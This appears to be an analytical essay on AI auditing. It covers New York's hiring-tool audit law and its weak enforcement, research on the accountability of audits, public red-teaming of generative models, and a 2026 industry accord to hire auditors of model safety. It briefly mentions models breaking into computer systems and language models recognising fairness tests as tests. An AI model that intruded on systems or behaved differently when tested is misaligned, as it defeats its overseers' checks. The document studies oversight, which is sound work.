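One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones. Some auditors also saw changes inside companies. One said clients had begun to think about responsible AI and adopt its language. Another said having a single document about a system helped non-technical staff see that they could have a say in how their company used AI.

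Counting published audits misses these effects. It also misses employers that stopped using a tool, as one told Wright and colleagues it had done for New York jobs. If that tool was biased, the law may have protected applicants without producing an audit. The law may also have sent applicants back to human recruiters who were no fairer, and nobody has measured which happened more often. The auditors' accounts of changed attitudes also deserve some caution, because several of the auditors sell the services that a company newly interested in responsible AI would buy.

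### Later evidence on the audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) soon produced a larger collection in *Auditing the Audits*, gathering every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The Cornell study found 13 distinct reports, but the difference does not show how fast compliance grew, because Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year, used auditors' websites and other researchers' lists, and did not limit themselves to a sample of employers.

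They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. But much of that software may only store applications or play a minor part in decisions, and some of the companies may not use it to hire in New York.

The collection also showed how easily audits disappear from the public record. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report vanished before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to leave it out.

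Most of the audits reported no ratios that would violate the four-fifths rule. But many applicants had not given their race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues showed that the tools could often be in violation once those applicants were included. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, an impact ratio of 0.90. It also selects 30 of 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If those 30 were all men and the 70 it rejected were all women, the true selection rates would be 130 of 230 for men and 90 of 270 for women, and the ratio would fall to 0.59. This worst case is unlikely and doesn't prove that the tool is biased, but it means that a published ratio of 0.90 may offer little reassurance.

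Gerchick and colleagues also criticize audits that combine data from different sources without explaining how, poorly use "test data" in place of real applicants' records, or rely on measures that do not match how employers use the tools. Many of these problems had already come up in the interviews, and the published documents confirm that they were not limited to a few auditors.

### Enforcement under scrutiny

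In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called the DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. No one has proved these violations, and one company could account for more than one of them, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

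Enforcement depends on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that applicants were satisfied.

The DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures, and use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. The interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because an official who sees how a recruiter uses a score can judge whether the law applies. Officials could then identify employers that wrongly decided they did not need an audit, which they cannot do by reviewing only published audits.

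The agency has since become more aggressive in general. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and analytics, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, had by then been commissioner for about ten months. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws.

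So far, the agency's most visible work has been for consumers. WilmerHale lists personalized pricing, hidden fees, subscriptions and customer service among the agency's priorities, alongside algorithmic decision-making. Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the AI rule the DCWP proposed in October would require businesses to disclose customer service chatbots and let customers speak to a person. The rule does not deal with hiring. It is unclear whether the agency has yet penalized an employer under Local Law 144. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which could supply some of the missing information about their use.

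### How to repair the law

Between them, the two 2024 papers propose six main repairs. Each addresses a different weakness, and none would be enough alone.

| Proposed repair | Problem it would address | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Define coverage by a tool's purpose | Employers can decide that they are exempt because of how they weigh a score | Employers that hide their use of a tool |
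| Create a central repository of audits | Audits are hard to find and can disappear | Audits that employers never submit |
| Set a minimum impact ratio | Employers can keep using a tool with a poor ratio | Ratios that rest on selected or guessed data |
| Place duties on vendors | Vendors can refuse to share data or change a tool | Differences in how employers use the same tool |
| Set standards for auditors | Methods vary and conflicts of interest go unchecked | Data that auditors cannot obtain |
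| Guarantee auditors access to data | Companies can delay audits or show auditors only part of the record | Demographic data that nobody collected |

Defining the covered software by its purpose would do the most to end null compliance. If the law covered any software designed to screen or rank applicants, an outsider who learned that an employer used such a product would know that an audit was due. Some employers would then have to pay for audits of scores they barely look at, but that seems reasonable in exchange for a duty that outsiders can check.

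A repository would make audits easier to compare and keep old ones available after new ones are published. It would do little to stop employers from withholding audits if they remained responsible for submitting their own reports. Requiring auditors to file every completed audit directly with the city would prevent this, though employers might respond by asking for informal tests before they commission an official audit.

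A minimum ratio would be the riskiest repair to adopt first. It would give an audit consequences, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to select favorable data, and the ratio for a small group can fall below any threshold by chance. It could also prompt a legal challenge from a federal government that objects to liability based on unequal outcomes. Rules on data and minimum group sizes would have to be in place before it.

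Groves and colleagues look to financial auditing as a model for standards. There, a public board oversees the auditors of listed companies, and they suggest a similar body for algorithmic auditors, perhaps with an ombudsman to handle complaints. They also want legal protection for auditors who collect data without a company's permission, since they could be prosecuted under American anti-hacking law.

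Imposing legal duties on vendors would remove much of the struggle over data. One interviewee proposed that vendors publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools, which would also reveal who those employers are. New York City has little power over software companies based elsewhere, so a state or national legislature is better placed to impose such duties.

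## Can audits and red-teaming hold AI developers to account?

The proposed changes to New York's law would make more audits public and improve their reliability, but someone still has to act on a bad result. Birhane and colleagues looked for such action after a much wider range of audits, by academics, journalists, activists, regulators, law firms and consultants. They found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

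### Which audits had consequences

The academic part of the survey covers 341 papers from 2018 to 2022, drawn from conference proceedings and two large libraries of computing research. Most of the audits examined a product, a model or an algorithm. Others examined training data, and 15 were "ecosystem audits", which also cover the people and institutions around a system. The remaining papers discussed auditing itself. When outsiders could not access a commercial product, auditors could test a close substitute. One audit of Proctorio, an exam-monitoring service, tested the open-source image software that the company had built its product on.

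Few of the academic audits asked anyone to change anything. The word "accountability" appeared in the abstracts of 14% of product audits and 9% of data audits, compared with 33% of ecosystem audits. An author can demand a remedy without using that word, but Birhane and colleagues reached the same view by reading the papers. Academics mostly aim for publication, and many prominent papers had co-authors at large technology companies who were examining their own employers' systems. But *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial software that guesses gender from photographs, led to improvements in the products it named, and another audit led the creators of a dataset called 80 Million Tiny Images to withdraw it.

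The survey found much clearer effects from audits done outside universities. After investigations by journalists at ProPublica and The Markup, the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using one of its audience tools for housing ads, and an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favored rich, urban patients went out of use. The ACLU won an injunction against algorithmic cuts to benefits for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

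Consultants' audits had much less visible effect. HireVue commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting and set its scope, and the audit gave no details of its dataset. The company later stopped using facial analysis in its tools, but it announced changes only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

This comparison favors journalists because the academic sample included hundreds of papers, good and bad, while the journalism sample consisted of two outlets famous for their investigations. Consultants and law firms also do confidential work, so an audit that persuaded a client to abandon a bad product might never become public. The survey is therefore better evidence of what consequential audits have in common than of how often audits have consequences.

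Birhane and colleagues think an audit's target and demands matter more than the quality of its measurements. An audit that names a company and asks for a specific change is harder to ignore. They also argue that an auditor's contractual status matters less than the audit's goals, design and communication. Their cases only partly support that claim, because nearly all the clear successes came from outsiders, who could publish without a client's permission. In most of those cases, the auditor also had help from someone who could compel a change, such as a court or regulator. *Gender Shades* shows that publicity is sometimes enough, but a company that cares little about its reputation can ignore it.

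### Many tools for measuring, few for what comes after

Existing tools offer little help to auditors who want to do more than measure. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which Vecchione co-wrote, draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and a catalog of tools. The latest version lists 435, including checklists, guidebooks and services as well as software. An earlier version covered 390 and sorted them by the audit stage they support.

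| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Decide which systems and harms to investigate | 43 |
| Standards | Set the expectations for judging a system | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Examine data or models through access the company provides | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the company's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain how a system behaves | 116 |
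| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organize a response to the harms found | 13 |

The counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools support several stages. Standards and performance analysis account for nearly three quarters of the entries. The researchers ran extra searches in the areas where they had found little, so a lack of searching does not explain the shortage there. But they searched in English and recruited interviewees largely through their own professional networks, so the catalog describes American and European practice.

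The number of tools is a poor guide to what auditors need. A journalist can publish a finding without special software, and advocacy depends more on organizations than on code. A need can also remain unmet when there are many tools. Of the standards tools, 75 were statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8% included any code or data. Practitioners still complained that they had no agreed way to conduct an audit. Some found the available frameworks too vague, and others too narrowly concerned with fairness. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop abstract that draws on the same kind of evidence, adds that evaluation tools often work in a single language and do not account for the context in which people use a model.

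Access to data was among the problems practitioners raised most often. For-profit companies had built three quarters of the transparency tools but only 19% of the data collection tools. Companies that offer access often require auditors to say in advance what they plan to test, which gives the companies time to prepare. One auditor at a civil society group said that those who get access are "usually the people who are willing to say nice things" about the technology.

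Auditors who collect their own data avoid this problem but face others. The programs they write to gather information from websites break whenever a site changes. Reddit and Twitter had also begun to charge for access that researchers relied on, and one interviewee blamed the charges on AI companies that were collecting the same data to train their models. Another wanted a mandatory "inspectability API", a standard connection through which researchers could test how a platform treats users with different profiles or in different places. That would help outside auditors more than another fairness toolkit, but platforms are unlikely to build it unless the law requires it.

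### Red-teaming and the public

Red-teaming can help with harms discovery, one of the stages with few tools. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers and the public have applied it to generative AI. The report is a joint project of Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a nonprofit. Vecchione and six co-authors interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. The first was at DEF CON, a large computer security conference, in August 2023. The others were the AI Democracy Projects, which involved local election officials, and Hack the Future Greenwood, which worked with local community organizations. ARVA had helped host the DEF CON event, so the researchers were not wholly detached from what they studied.

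In most red-teaming exercises, organizers give a group of people access to a model and invite them to provoke bad behavior, usually by typing prompts and adapting them to the answers. Someone then analyzes the results so that the developer can fix the model and test later ones. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to disclose how they test those models adversarially.

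Red-teamers look for failures rather than sampling ordinary use, so the number they find depends on how long they search and how inventive they are. Unlike New York's audits, red-teaming therefore does not produce comparable rates. Finding fifty failures in one model and ten in another does not show that the second is safer. Birhane and colleagues also require an audit to have a stated expectation for the model to meet, but red-teaming often begins without one. It can still reveal what a later audit should measure.

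Singh and colleagues object that red-teaming by prompting is a narrow version of an older practice. Military and security red teams also question an organization's plans and routines, and researchers who studied the Challenger space shuttle disaster found causes in normal working practices. Someone who gets a chatbot to produce dangerous instructions still does not know whether the company's staff had seen the problem and released the model anyway. Finding that out requires interviews and internal documents.

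What red-teaming finds depends on who decides what counts as harm. In February 2024, Google's Gemini depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Image models often show chief executives only as white men, and Google had tried to correct this bias by adding diversity terms to users' requests without telling them. Some critics thought a model should not reproduce historical bias, while others saw the correction as "woke" or as bad history. Red-teamers from these two camps would report different failures in the same model. If the company supplies the list of harms to look for, it settles part of the dispute before testing starts.

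One industry practitioner told the researchers that she had helped organize a public competition because she thought a broad range of people needs to keep defining safety. Singh and colleagues agree, and draw on the philosopher John Dewey's view that democracy should bring conflicts of interest into the open. Broad participation makes it more likely that someone notices a given harm, but it doesn't settle what to do when participants want opposite things, and the developer still makes that choice.

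Singh and colleagues ask whether the public at these events is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". A volunteer can be both, since finding a flaw may protect other users and provide useful work for the company. Participants also learn how models fail. But they can test only systems that companies have already built, and have no say in whether or how to build them. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on the same kind of event, distinguishes instrumental from deliberative feedback. Roughly, the first helps a developer improve a model, and the second lets people debate what the model should do.

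The report recommends that red-teamers examine the organization behind a model and the society it enters, that the public take part earlier in development, and that developers respond accountably to what participants find. It also calls for a public discussion of what counts as a "reasonable expectation of safety", starting from people's everyday experiences of harm. The demand for accountable responses matters most, because a company can otherwise collect the findings and ignore them. Goodwill is a weak basis for such responses, but if a company publicly committed before the event to answer each serious finding by a fixed date, participants could at least see whether it had kept its word.

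At a panel on the report, Vecchione spoke about participation and accountability. Data & Society's *Red Teaming Generative AI Harm* lists Lama Ahmad of OpenAI as speaking on the value of human red-teaming. It lists Tarleton Gillespie of Microsoft Research as speaking on red-teaming's roots in content moderation, where workers also look at harmful material so that other users don't have to. Camille François of Columbia University spoke on global policy and open-source infrastructure.

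Later research supports the complaint that red-teaming is too narrow. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, presented at a 2026 conference, found that practitioners who build red-teaming datasets overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user when they think about risk. Advice about fasting, for example, may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Vecchione's interviews about chatbots raise the same problem, because single-prompt tests cannot show how relying on a chatbot for emotional support over several months affects a person.

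### Whether to repair audits or look elsewhere

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2023 that audits can entrench that power. An audit checks whether a product meets some standard, which can divert attention from whether the company should sell it at all. An audit can also lend credibility to a company that chose the auditor and wrote the instructions.

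Vecchione and her co-authors accept much of this. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audits by a company's own staff or contractors may give false assurance, or rule out stronger remedies such as abolishing a system. Birhane and colleagues say audits are poorly suited to gradual harms such as the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. But Vecchione and her co-authors still want to fix audits through legal protection for outside auditors, better access to data and real consequences for companies.

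The HireVue case supports AI Now's suspicion, since the company controlled the audit and an outside complaint preceded the changes. The Idaho and liver transplant cases support the repairers, because scrutiny there ended the harmful use of an algorithm rather than just improving the algorithm. Case studies of individual audits cannot settle the remaining dispute, which is whether lawmakers who require audits then feel less need to pass stricter rules. But New York's law shows the danger, because an employer can comply with it fully and still use a tool with a very poor impact ratio.

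### The auditors that six AI companies promised to hire

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House, and on December 3 they agreed to dates for carrying it out. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they pledged to set up an internal team and bring in an outside auditor by the end of the year, both to monitor "model safety". By then they must also announce how they will introduce internal controls, including some to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date.

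The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Vecchione's papers on auditing came out before the accord, so any conclusions drawn from them about it are applications of her research, not her stated views.

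The dated commitments do not define model safety or give anyone outside the companies a say in the auditors' instructions, so the companies will probably write those instructions. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no stated expectations to test against. In that case, their work would not yet be an audit as Birhane and colleagues define one. Birhane and colleagues would also class these auditors as internal, whatever the White House calls them, because they have contracts with the companies.

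The scope of an audit matters more for general-purpose models than for hiring tools. A résumé screener makes one kind of decision, and New York's rules prescribe a formula for assessing it. A general-purpose model does thousands of things, and its worst failures may be rare. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, a random sample of 10,000 uses will miss it about 99% of the time. The auditor has to decide which dangers to look for and try to provoke them, so red-teaming will probably be a large part of the audit.

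*Who gets access.* The companies' auditors could have much better access than New York's, who had to get records from vendors with no duty to share them. An AI developer can open its records and models, including models it has not released, to an auditor, but none of the dated commitments requires it to. Independent researchers gain nothing from the accord's deadlines and will still mostly test what the public can use. Even full access leaves technical problems. Developers keep changing their models, so a finding can soon be out of date, and the language models that Vohra and Ravikiran questioned could usually identify a simple fairness test as a test.

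The companies have promised to announce a plan for their controls, but there is no deadline for publishing the auditors' findings. *Outsider Oversight* describes the risk that companies will choose which findings to share and keep the rest behind nondisclosure agreements. New York employers withheld audits even though the law required them to publish, so AI companies that face no deadline can be expected to withhold more. AI companies do have one reason that the employers lacked, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system could help attackers. That justifies leaving out technical details, but not the auditor's name, the questions the auditor asked or the overall conclusion.

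A committee of the company's own board does the review, and the published deadlines carry no penalty for a failed or late audit. After a bad result, the board could still have the developer retrain the model, restrict it or delay its release, whereas a New York employer usually rents its software and can only stop using it or ask the vendor for changes. But the developer's options cost money and may let a competitor get ahead, and Birhane and colleagues note that internal auditors often struggle to persuade the people in charge to act.

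The accord is easier to check than New York's law in one respect. The six companies made their promise by name, so the problem of null compliance does not arise. If one of them has not announced an auditor by January 1, reporters and legislators will know which company to question. Each company could give them more information by publishing its auditor's instructions before the audit starts, along with a list of findings that would delay a release.
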